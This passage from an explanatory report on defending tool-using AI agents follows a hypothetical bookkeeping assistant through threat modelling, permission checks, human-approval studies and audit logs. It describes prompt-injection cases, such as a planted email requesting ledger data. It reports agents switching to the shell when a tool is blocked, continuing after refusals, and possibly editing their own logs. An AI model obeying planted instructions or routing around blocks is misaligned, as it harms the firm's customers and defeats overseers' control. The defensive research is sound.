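Meta's rule requires supervision, such as human approval, for an agent that needs all three properties. Meta based the rule partly on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Property C covers more than external communication, so an agent that can delete files has it even if it can't send anything out.

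The office assistant has all three properties. It reads strangers' email, has access to the ledger and can send messages or run commands. The firm could remove one property in several ways:

| Properties left | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Email goes only to trusted addresses or after the bookkeeper approves it, and `run_command` goes or gets the same approval step | Fewer reminders go out unattended |
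| B and C | The assistant reads messages only from trusted senders | It misses most customers' replies |
| A and C | The assistant loses access to the ledger and the mailbox's private contents | It can't check invoices |

The firm could also split the job between two sessions. The first would read the inbox and return only a yes or no on whether Harlow has written about the invoice. The second, a fresh session with no access to the inbox, would then check the ledger and send the reminder. As long as the ledger contained no text from outsiders, a hostile email could at worst change whether a reminder went out.

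The rule treats each property as either present or absent, so a tool that sends one fixed reminder has property C just as `run_command` does. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no measurements of how much the rule reduces harm. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule isn't meant to cover an agent's own mistakes.

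### Harm without an attacker

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method from safety engineering, covers mistakes as well as attacks. Engineers use it for systems such as aircraft, where parts that each work correctly can still cause an accident together. They start with the losses they want to prevent, draw who or what controls each process, and examine every *control action*. A control action is a command from a controller to the thing it controls, such as an agent's tool call.

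*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the ways a control action can be unsafe: someone gives it, doesn't give it, gives it too early or late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the office assistant, this leads to questions that need no attacker:

| Unsafe when the assistant... | `send_email` | `run_command` |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it | Harlow gets a reminder for an invoice it has paid | A conversion overwrites the original spreadsheet |
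| Withholds it | Harlow gets no reminder, but the bookkeeper believes one was sent | The firm works from last month's figures |
| Mistimes it | The reminder goes out before the day's payments reach the ledger | The conversion starts while someone is editing the file |
| Stops it wrongly | A batch stops halfway, and a second run sends duplicates | A half-converted file looks complete |

An auditor looking only for dangerous operations would miss the second row, because there is no call to examine. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a slightly longer checklist, which also includes actions in the wrong order, to a system whose language models call outside services. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool that relies on a language model. It identifies hazards including a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed while errors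 remain unresolved.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to a colleague. This disclosure happens even though nobody attacks the agent and each tool works as intended.

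They begin with the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Colleagues value timely notice, so a late or missing notification is also a loss. The developers then identify behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it. Finally, they turn the requirements into rules that a program can check:

| Requirement | Rule |
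|---|---|
| Notifications contain only essential details, unless the user authorises more | No call to `send_email` may include data that is private to the recipient |
| Attendees promptly learn of every change | After each call to `update_event`, the agent must email every attendee |

The second rule requires an action. A security reviewer might treat every email as a risk to reduce, and an agent that sent no email would satisfy the privacy rule.

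Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for violations. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found no violations once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The test covered sequences of limited length in a simplified model, not a running agent, and the result depends on someone correctly labelling the appointment as private.

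STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that lead to losses. The office assistant's four tools already give 16 combinations to consider. Doshi and colleagues recommend the approach for agents with a narrow task, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent meant to do anything.

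### Ranking by effect, reversibility, privilege and exposure

A threat model usually contains more problems than a firm can fix at once. The criterion it uses to rank them affects which come first:

| Criterion | Question | First in the office assistant | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the worst effect? | `run_command` | Ignores whether the firm could recover |
| Reversibility | Can the firm undo the effect? | `send_email`, if the server has backups and can't make outside connections | Ranks a trivial email above a costly but repairable outage |
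| Privilege | What can the tool's credentials reach? | `run_command` or `query_accounts`, depending on the server account | Ignores how far the tool restricts the use of those credentials |
| Exposure | Who can influence the call? | No clear first, since text from the inbox can influence later calls to any tool | Can't separate tools that share a conversation |

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) puts a number on severity. In the version Aviv and colleagues used, the score is:

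$$\mathrm{AIVSS} = \frac{\mathrm{CVSS} + \mathrm{AARS}}{2} \times \mathrm{ThM} \times \mathrm{MF}$$

CVSS is a standard severity score for software flaws, from 0 to 10. AARS adds up ten features of agents, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. ThM measures how far the threat has got in practice, and MF measures how much exposure remains after any defences. Aviv and colleagues used 0.97 for ThM, because they were assessing demonstrations, not real-world attacks, and 1 for MF. One threat, in which misleading text influences a purchase before the user authorises it, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and an AARS of 6.5, which gives 7.2. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are "High", and eight of the 48 threats reached that band in at least one deployment.

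Because AIVSS averages the two scores, it can understate serious conventional flaws. With the same multipliers, a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 but no agent features would score 4.9, or "Medium", so a firm that sorted every flaw by AIVSS could put off fixing it. The ten features also leave out reversibility.

Different people can get similar results from the scoring system. Eight participants rated 15 threats each, and 111 of the 120 severity bands (92.5%) matched the original rater's. However, the bands are broad, and the participants had the same instructions and worked through two practice examples first. Their agreement shows that the scoring is repeatable, but it doesn't show that a "High" threat will cause more harm than a "Medium" one.

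OpenAI's guide gives more weight to what an agent can finish without a decision from anyone else, which it calls the *maximum completed effect*. If the bookkeeper had to approve every message, the maximum completed effect of `send_email` would be a draft. The guide also distinguishes an agent's reach (everything it can access or affect) from its *blast radius*, the harm still possible after security controls. Requiring approval for emails would shrink the blast radius, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from reading the ledger or leaking it through `run_command`.

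This is a useful way to rank points of action because it gives credit for guards that work and accounts for reversibility. It covers more of the problem than the stakes of the matching occupation or AgentLens's score, which combines the severity of the weaknesses on a path with the path's length. But it depends on knowing which guards work, so an auditor still needs test results.

### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

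Risk assessments often multiply an event's severity by its likelihood. For agents, the likelihood is usually much less certain than the severity. An auditor can work out that `send_email` could send the ledger to a stranger, but not how many strangers will try to make that happen this year.

Tests measure an attack's success rate only for the inputs the tester chose. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user made one particular request. The rate for other requests could be much higher or lower. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring the share of test scenarios in which an agent does something unsafe. That share also depends on the tester's choices, because adding easy scenarios lowers it without any change to the agent.

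Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a defence fails once in 200 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 hostile emails succeeds is about 92%. A real attacker might do better by learning from each failure. This is why Dehghantanha and Homayoun prefer to run each test several times and count it as a failure if any run fails. Doshi and colleagues conclude that even unlikely failures may be unacceptable for medical records or customer data, and prefer rules that block an unsafe flow every time.

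The calculation is still hard once defences are added. Schneider recommends *attack trees*, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps it requires, with a bypass rate for each defence. In his illustrative example, a filter blocks about 85% of injected instructions and another guardrail blocks about 70%. If the two failed independently, about 4.5% of attacks would get past both (0.15 × 0.30). But wording that gets past one may well get past the other, and in the worst case about 15% of attacks would get through. An auditor would need to test the defences together to find the actual rate.

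A measured rate may also become outdated, because developers change models, prompts and tools, and each change can alter how an agent responds to the same message. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore recommend repeating tests and recalibrating the scenarios from time to time.

OpenAI's guide leaves probability out of its basic questions. They cover what the agent can access or change, which outcomes are irreversible or hard to detect, which untrusted inputs can influence the agent, and what independently limits the damage. The office assistant's developers could answer most of these from the code and account settings, without knowing how often anyone will attack it.

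## Permission checks and human approval before an action

An independent limit on damage usually means a check on the operation itself. The check has to run after the model proposes an operation and before it takes effect, and a map of the agent shows where that is. An inbox filter runs too early, before anyone knows which call the model will produce, and a log can only record an email that the firm can no longer recall. For `send_email`, the check belongs in the few lines of the harness where the recipient and text are fixed but the mail server has received nothing. If anything changes the arguments after the check, the check has to run again.

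### One call to `send_email`

Suppose the bookkeeper has asked for a reminder about Harlow Ltd's March invoice, and a message in the inbox asks for Harlow's account history at a new address. The model then produces a single call that covers both:

| Part of the call | What the model proposes | What the bookkeeper authorised | What the mailbox token permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The new address | Harlow Ltd | Anyone |
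| Content | A reminder and the account history | A reminder about one invoice | Anything |
| Number of messages | One | One, if the invoice is unpaid | As many as the mail server accepts |

The mail server will accept this call because the token permits it. Whether the call should go ahead depends on the third column, which the program must infer from one sentence the bookkeeper typed.

The check can't reject every detail that the bookkeeper left out, because the assistant had to look up the amount and Harlow's address. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) allows text from a tool to supply details of something the user has authorised, but not to add a new recipient, operation or effect.

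### Separating the suggestion from the permission

The paper's system, SARA, applies this distinction between the agent and the software that runs its tools:

1. SARA turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, operations and recipients.
2. A language model examines each tool result separately from the user's task and decides whether the text urges an action. If it does, SARA records the tool, argument and value that the text suggested.
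3. From then on, every call with a side effect needs a full review.

A call $c$ passes the full review only if it has three kinds of support:

$$\mathrm{Auth}(c) = G(c) \land C(c) \land A(c)$$

$G$ means that the operation and its target fall within the contract. $C$ means that everything the call depends on came from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. $A$ means that every argument has an acceptable origin. If the new address first appeared in a request to send something there, it needs support from the bookkeeper's own request to be acceptable, even if a later search finds it again.

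The test used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDyn's tasks depend more on information the agent finds during the task. Together they contain 233 ordinary tasks and 8,730 attacks.

| Model and test set | Successful attacks, without and with SARA | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with SARA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.8%, 0.06% | 72.5%, 66.7% |
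| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.1%, 0.17% | 65.0%, 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.3%, 0.62% | 87.7%, 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.9%, 0.63% | 79.0%, 67.1% |

SARA lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 6 to 12 percentage points. On attack tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it also roughly doubled the amount of text the models read. CaMeL, a stricter design that isolates untrusted data, let through fewer attacks in three of the four settings but lowered ordinary task completion by 16 to 40 points. Without SARA's veto on tool-call arguments, attack success with GPT-4o-mini rose to about 2.5% on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn, because a call can suit the task and still have the wrong recipient.

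Both models are old and small by late-2026 standards, and the attacks used four standard wordings that nobody had adapted to SARA. The design also has a gap, because full review begins only after a tool result looks like an instruction. SARA wouldn't review a reminder that the model sent to the wrong customer through its own mistake.

### Choosing between two actions

SARA judges each call in isolation, but blocking a call also has drawbacks. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposed action with an alternative at the "commitment point". In its example, the user wants a bill paid into account B, but the invoice the agent reads contains a line redirecting the money to account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. The alternative to paying C is to pay B or to refuse.

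PROVISO labels each piece of text as trusted, external, part of the proposed action $P_0$ or part of the alternative $P_1$. A small trained network then estimates a value $\hat V$ for each action, meaning how likely it is to turn out both safe and useful, and PROVISO picks:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{P_0, P_1\}} \big(\hat V(x, a) - \tau_a\big)$$

Here $x$ is everything known before the decision. The offsets $\tau_a$ set how much evidence PROVISO needs before it departs from the proposed action, and the developers choose them on separate data. There were four main tests:

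| Test set | Alternative to the proposed action | Security result | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench (add-on packages for agents) | Reject the package | Caught 83% of malicious packages | Rejected 1% of harmless ones |
| ANCHOR (harmful requests) | Refuse | Harm score of zero | Completed all 80 ordinary tasks |
| ToolSafe (single tool calls) | Block the call | Missed one unsafe call | Blocked five harmless calls |
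| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | Another run of the same task | 0.28% of attacks succeeded | Completed 88% of ordinary tasks |

On AgentDojo, the defence SecAlign completed one more ordinary task out of 97 but let through 3.46% of attacks.

These results somewhat overstate PROVISO's advantage. Yan and colleagues trained it separately for each test set on labelled examples, but ran the rival defences with their released prompts. On AgentDojo, PROVISO ran the whole task two ways in a copy of the environment and then chose one run, rather than stopping a call halfway through the task. To do the same, the wholesale firm would need a working copy of its mailbox and ledger, as well as labelled outcomes.

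### Proving the rule in advance

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier design, prepares its checks before the agent starts. It uses a language model to turn a written rule, such as "reminders go only to the address in the ledger", into a short Python function and a list of conditions that the function must meet. After clearing up ambiguities and running tests, it passes both to a program verifier, which tries to prove that the function always meets its conditions, using the same kind of contract that Weng and colleagues applied to model calls. While the agent runs, the function allows or refuses each action.

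Miculicich and colleagues tested four models against the four kinds of attack in Agent Security Bench. The average attack success rate fell from 50–64% to zero. Three models had task completion rates 9 to 15 percentage points lower than when they were not under attack, while the fourth had a slightly higher rate.

VeriGuard and a language model that simply judged whether each action complied with the policy both reduced attack success to zero on this benchmark. VeriGuard completed more tasks (57% to 85%, against 40% to 68% for the language model), so its advantage was in task completion, not security.

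What happens after a refusal also affects how much work gets done. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action, including any harmless calls in it | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
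| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The proof covers the function but not its inputs. A language model writes the conditions, so someone has to check that they match the firm's intent. A language model also extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data at run time, and if it misreads the recipient, a proven function will approve the wrong email. For `send_email`, the harness already holds the recipient as a separate argument, so ordinary code could pass it to the function instead.

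### A deployed check on outgoing data

OpenAI's Safe Url protects a less obvious point of action, loading a web address. An address can contain data that the site receiving the request can record, so an agent could leak a customer's name just by loading an image whose address contains it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate crawler builds an index of public addresses without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI chose not to rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one, and a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click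 through them.

OpenAI's check of web addresses against a public index covers searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research, and page visits and bookmarks in its browser, Atlas. It doesn't establish that a page's content is truthful or free of planted instructions. OpenAI gives no figures for how many leaks the check stops or how often it interrupts people, so the argument for it rests on its design. That design is sound for web addresses, but there is no public index of emails to match against, so a check on `send_email` would have to compare the message with the task.

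### Which actions need a person

An approval prompt is worth the interruption when an action's effect is hard to undo and code can't tell whether the user wants it. A prompt before `read_inbox` would waste the bookkeeper's time. Code can check a reminder to the address in the ledger, but a person needs to approve a new address for Harlow, because a real change of address and a fraudulent one can look the same.

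Anthropic sorts actions in a similar way for Claude Code, its coding agent. In *auto mode*, a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review, partly because programmers can inspect and reverse such edits. The second model reviews shell commands, web requests and the use of outside tools. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the second model should never approve, including sending secrets to outsiders. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

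*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Recovery can differ greatly even between two commands of the same type. Recreating a deleted spreadsheet takes a minute if it was converted from another file, but may take a week if it was the only copy of the original.

### How often people approve without looking

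Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern.

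Anthropic also reports an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command:

| | Reviewed by the tester | Reviewed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Stopped by this reviewer only | 6 | 800 |

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful, and Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because they were the same throughout.

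Many people stop answering permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 user reports. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

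People outside the software industry also approve a lot. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task:

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Prompted overreach that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 40% |
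| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10 | 46% |
| The participant's own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% |

Participants could set standing rules to "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the agent proposed an action. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because a user can welcome a call to the airport they didn't request. But Yan's results count against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to more careful answers.

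### What the reviewer must see

An approval prompt that shows only the next step can leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Following a planted instruction, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. Only someone who knows what went into the file and what the user said at the start can see the problem.

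Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
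| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The fourth screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact transfer, and a one-sentence description of what the transfer would do, with links to the events it is based on. For the office assistant, the description might be "This message contains Harlow's account history and goes to an address that isn't in the ledger."

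Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 points better and a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 worse. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the arranged version. Real reviewers see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they would probably be less alert.

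Sometimes a user's request has an effect they don't expect. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrites the source code. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The paper's system first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approver a report of what changed. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record, so a person could read it too. This works for files and databases, but a sandbox can't show what the recipient of an email will do with it.

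### Fewer prompts, or another model

These findings make a reasonable case for asking people less often. People become less attentive as prompts accumulate, and code can settle many questions without them. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that compares each action with the user's restriction and the history of the files involved. When it automatically blocked violations and unclear cases, one agent's unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed ordinary tasks fell from 104 to 100. The researchers suggest sending the unclear cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

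Developers are now letting a model approve actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this feature as a preview in March. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, give the best evidence against relying on this. They recorded what the approving models in three coding agents did with actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised:

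| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

This seems to contradict Anthropic's 89%, but Anthropic's commands were plainly dangerous, while Yang and colleagues' were mostly routine operations on the wrong target, such as deleting a coworker's old files. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The test tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

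A stronger model can't apply a permission rule that nobody has given it. When Yang and colleagues substituted stronger models, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more out-of-scope actions. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because its stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. Adding one sentence about the permitted scope helped much more, reducing approvals of those 143 actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, and a busy user would write less complete ones.

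Even with the scope stated, Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, apparently because it judged the possible damage limited.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own tests. An early version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approving model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic hides tool results from this model so that planted text can't influence it, but the model then can't check who owns a file or a job. In Yang and colleagues' tests, when the scope was explicit, showing tool results to the checkers cut their misses from 9% to 2%. Developers have to choose between hiding tool results and showing them, or find a safe way to pass on selected facts.

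A model is probably better than a tired person at reviewing a long run of routine commands. But it is a poor substitute for the bookkeeper for checking whether Harlow has really moved, because the bookkeeper can phone and ask. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When another tool has the same effect

A check on `send_email` protects the ledger only if the agent has no other way to send it out. `run_command` may be able to contact a mail server or upload a file, and neither action would trigger an approval prompt attached to `send_email`.

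Agents easily switch to another tool when one is unavailable. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Code on 45 coding tasks without its file-editing tools. The model edited files through the shell instead, and its score stayed within one task of the normal runs. The study measured what a harness contributes, not security, but an auditor should expect an agent to work around a blocked tool in the same way if it still has a general-purpose one.

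A refusal can prompt an agent to try another approach. After one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent carried on in a different way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. When auto mode blocks an action, Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block, but that instruction exists only in the prompt.

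An auditor can use the map to list every route to the same effect and place the check where those routes meet. For the office assistant, the developers could keep the mailbox token in a separate mail service that checks every message, and stop the server account from making any other outside connections.

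## Records and inventories for audit

A mail service that checks every message can also keep a record of it. Suppose Harlow Ltd complains in May that a stranger has received its account history. An auditor needs to know which tools and permissions the office assistant had on the day of the disclosure, which calls it made with which arguments, who authorised them, and what changed as a result. The auditor can't rely on the current settings for this, because the developers may have changed them since.

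### One record for `send_email`

For the ordinary reminder about the March invoice, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Call identifier | c-0412 |
| Agent version | Harness 3.2, with the model's version and fingerprints of the system prompt and tool descriptions |
| Requested by | The bookkeeper, signed in at 09:02 |
| Request | "Check whether Harlow Ltd has paid its March invoice and send a reminder if it hasn't" |
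| Credentials | The bookkeeper's mailbox token, which can send to anyone |
| Tool | `send_email` |
| Arguments | To `accounts@harlow.example`, with the full subject and text |
| Source of the arguments | Address and amount match the ledger entry returned by call c-0411 |
| Check | Recipient is in the ledger: passed. Human approval: not required |
| Attempt | Submitted to the mail server at 09:04:11 |
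| Result | Accepted at 09:04:12, with the server's message number |
| State before | No reminder for this invoice in the sent folder |
| State after | One reminder in the sent folder, ledger unchanged |

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar fields, including the source of each argument, whether the user confirmed the action, and the change in the environment. If a person approved the message, the record should include what the approval prompt showed, because people often approve actions without seeing the details that matter.

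The source of the arguments is the hardest field to fill in. The address matches the ledger, but the model wrote it out itself, and the same address may also appear in an email. The harness can therefore record only that the address matches, not where it came from. A successful result doesn't prove delivery either, because a mail server can accept a message that never reaches Harlow.

### What a log of calls leaves out

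A log of tool calls records each request the harness sent to a tool and what the tool returned, but not what else the tool's code did. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, since revised to cover 2026 models) gives the example of a harmless-sounding script that an agent runs while editing documents. The script also creates a folder that it has no permission to create. A later clean-up step deletes the folder, so the disk looks normal at the end, and the log shows only that the script ran.

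Their system, RAS-Eval, is for testing agents before release. It pairs the calls with the state of the environment:

$$\mathcal{T} = (e_1, \dots, e_N), \qquad \Sigma = (\sigma_0, \dots, \sigma_m)$$

Each event $e_i$ in the trajectory $\mathcal{T}$ is either a call, with the tool's name and arguments, or a return, with its result. The environment starts in state $\sigma_0$ and is in state $\sigma_j$ after the $j$-th completed call.

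Copying a whole computer's state after every call would cost too much, so RAS-Eval observes only the facts that its rules mention. The rules use *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as $\mathbf{G}$ ("at every moment") and $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some moment") to ordinary logic. Two rules for the office assistant might be:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{the mailbox forwards mail to an outside address})$$

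$$\mathbf{F}\,(\text{a reminder to Harlow is in the sent folder})$$

The first is a security rule, and the second checks that the job was done. RAS-Eval determines whether each fact is true or false at each step, then passes these values to nuXmv, an established program for checking temporal rules. If the mailbox forwarded mail after the third call and stopped after the fifth, the run would break the first rule even though the final settings looked fine. The check could still miss a change that a tool made and reversed within a single call.

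To find out how much the state adds, Fu and colleagues judged the same attacked runs in three ways. The agent was the coding harness OpenCode with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The percentages are the share of attacks that each method counted as successful:

| Where the attack was hidden | Calls and state throughout | Calls and final state | Calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text returned by a tool | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
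| A tool's description | 90.5% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Code in an add-on skill | 94.5% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Code inside a tool | 100.0% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| All attacks | 93.8% | 73.9% | 47.0% |

A log of calls works well when planted text persuades the model to make a harmful call, because the log records that call. It revealed none of the attacks hidden in a tool's own code. The calls-only column may slightly understate how well logs work, since Fu and colleagues deleted the conditions about the environment from their existing rules instead of writing new rules for logs. But better rules wouldn't help much where the log has no trace of the harmful operation.

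The high success rates don't measure everyday risk, because an attack-writing agent had up to 18 attempts to make each attack work and the researchers kept the best versions. The stolen data went to a server that the researchers controlled. A firm can't inspect an attacker's server, so it would need a record of its own outgoing connections.

An auditor could instead ask a language model to judge the log. Fu and colleagues tested this by changing the text of each run without changing what the agent had done, for example by adding a closing claim that it had worked securely. At least one of four such changes reversed the model's security verdict in 25% of runs, and in 41% when the judge could also inspect files. RAS-Eval's verdicts never changed, but this follows from its design, since its rules depend on events and states.

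Stable verdicts can still be wrong if the rules are wrong. On AgentDojo's tasks, RAS-Eval's automatically written rules matched the benchmark's own checks on 95% of security verdicts and 85% of task-completion verdicts. For their own benchmark, Fu and colleagues had to revise 128 of 956 task-completion rules, mostly because the rules were too strict. Each check takes about 0.3 seconds, which adds up to at most 7 to 11 seconds for a typical run if RAS-Eval checks after every event.

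The main drawback for an investigation is that someone has to choose in advance which facts to observe. If the auditor later wants to know whether the assistant changed a supplier's bank details, RAS-Eval will have observed them only if a rule mentioned them. Fu and colleagues can recover earlier states by repeating the recorded tool calls without the model, though some tools give different results the second time. The calls have to be repeated in a copy of the environment, because repeating `send_email` in the real one would send Harlow another reminder.

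### Recording in the harness and in the operating system

The firm could record the assistant's actions in the harness, in the operating system, or in both:

| Place | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The request, tool, arguments, approval and returned result | Whatever a tool's code does beyond its result, and any operation that bypasses the harness |
| Operating system | Processes, file changes, network connections and the accounts behind them | The user's request, the reason for the operation and the content of encrypted messages |

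The harness might log a `run_command` call that converts a spreadsheet. If the converter also starts a second program that opens the ledger's files, only the operating system's record will show it. For `send_email`, the harness has the better record, because the operating system records an encrypted connection to the mail server that looks much the same whether the message is for Harlow or a stranger.

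Li and colleagues likewise note that a system log can show that an agent deleted a file, but rarely why.

To use both records, the auditor needs a way to match them, such as a process number stored with each call identifier. Timestamps alone may not be enough when the harness runs several calls at once. If a tool runs on a supplier's server, neither record covers the work done there, so the auditor also needs the supplier's logs.

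The agent may also be able to alter its own records. `run_command` uses the same server account as the harness, so a command could edit any log that this account can write to. Li and colleagues, like Ying and colleagues in AgentTriage, assume that nobody can tamper with the stored evidence. For that assumption to hold, the firm would have to send each log entry to a separate system that the account can't edit.

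### Replaying a diagnosis

A company that runs several kinds of agent will have logs in several formats. AgentTriage translates them into one format with 13 types of event, using a small adapter for each runtime. It then diagnoses what happened:

1. It joins an attempted operation to its result if both have the same call identifier. Without a result, it doesn't assume that the operation succeeded.
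2. It picks the last completed operation in the run.
3. It traces backward from there through links that the runtime or adapter recorded. Matching text doesn't count as a link, and neither does the fact that one event came just before another.
4. It compares the operation with a policy fixed before the run, and cites the events behind each conclusion. If required evidence is missing, it reports that the evidence is insufficient.

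The diagnosis $D$ depends on three inputs:

$$D = C(\tau, v, \pi)$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded run, $v$ is the adapter's version and $\pi$ is the policy. The analysis uses no language model, so another auditor with the same inputs will get an identical diagnosis. AgentTriage replays the analysis, not the agent's actions, so it cannot send the email again.

Ying and colleagues tested AgentTriage on five runtimes, and its format could represent all 159 runs. Three of the runtimes supply their own call identifiers, but the adapter has to create them for TaskWeaver and Agent Zero, so the match between attempt and result in those two is only as reliable as the adapter.

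People then labelled a separate set of cases without seeing AgentTriage's answers. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it got the operation, its status and arguments, the policy outcome and the supporting evidence right. AgentTriage's diagnoses were correct in 85.8% of 120 cases, compared with 68.3% for a language model given the same data and output format. About 3.6% of AgentTriage's claims lacked support. Its worst result was 79.2%, on TaskWeaver.

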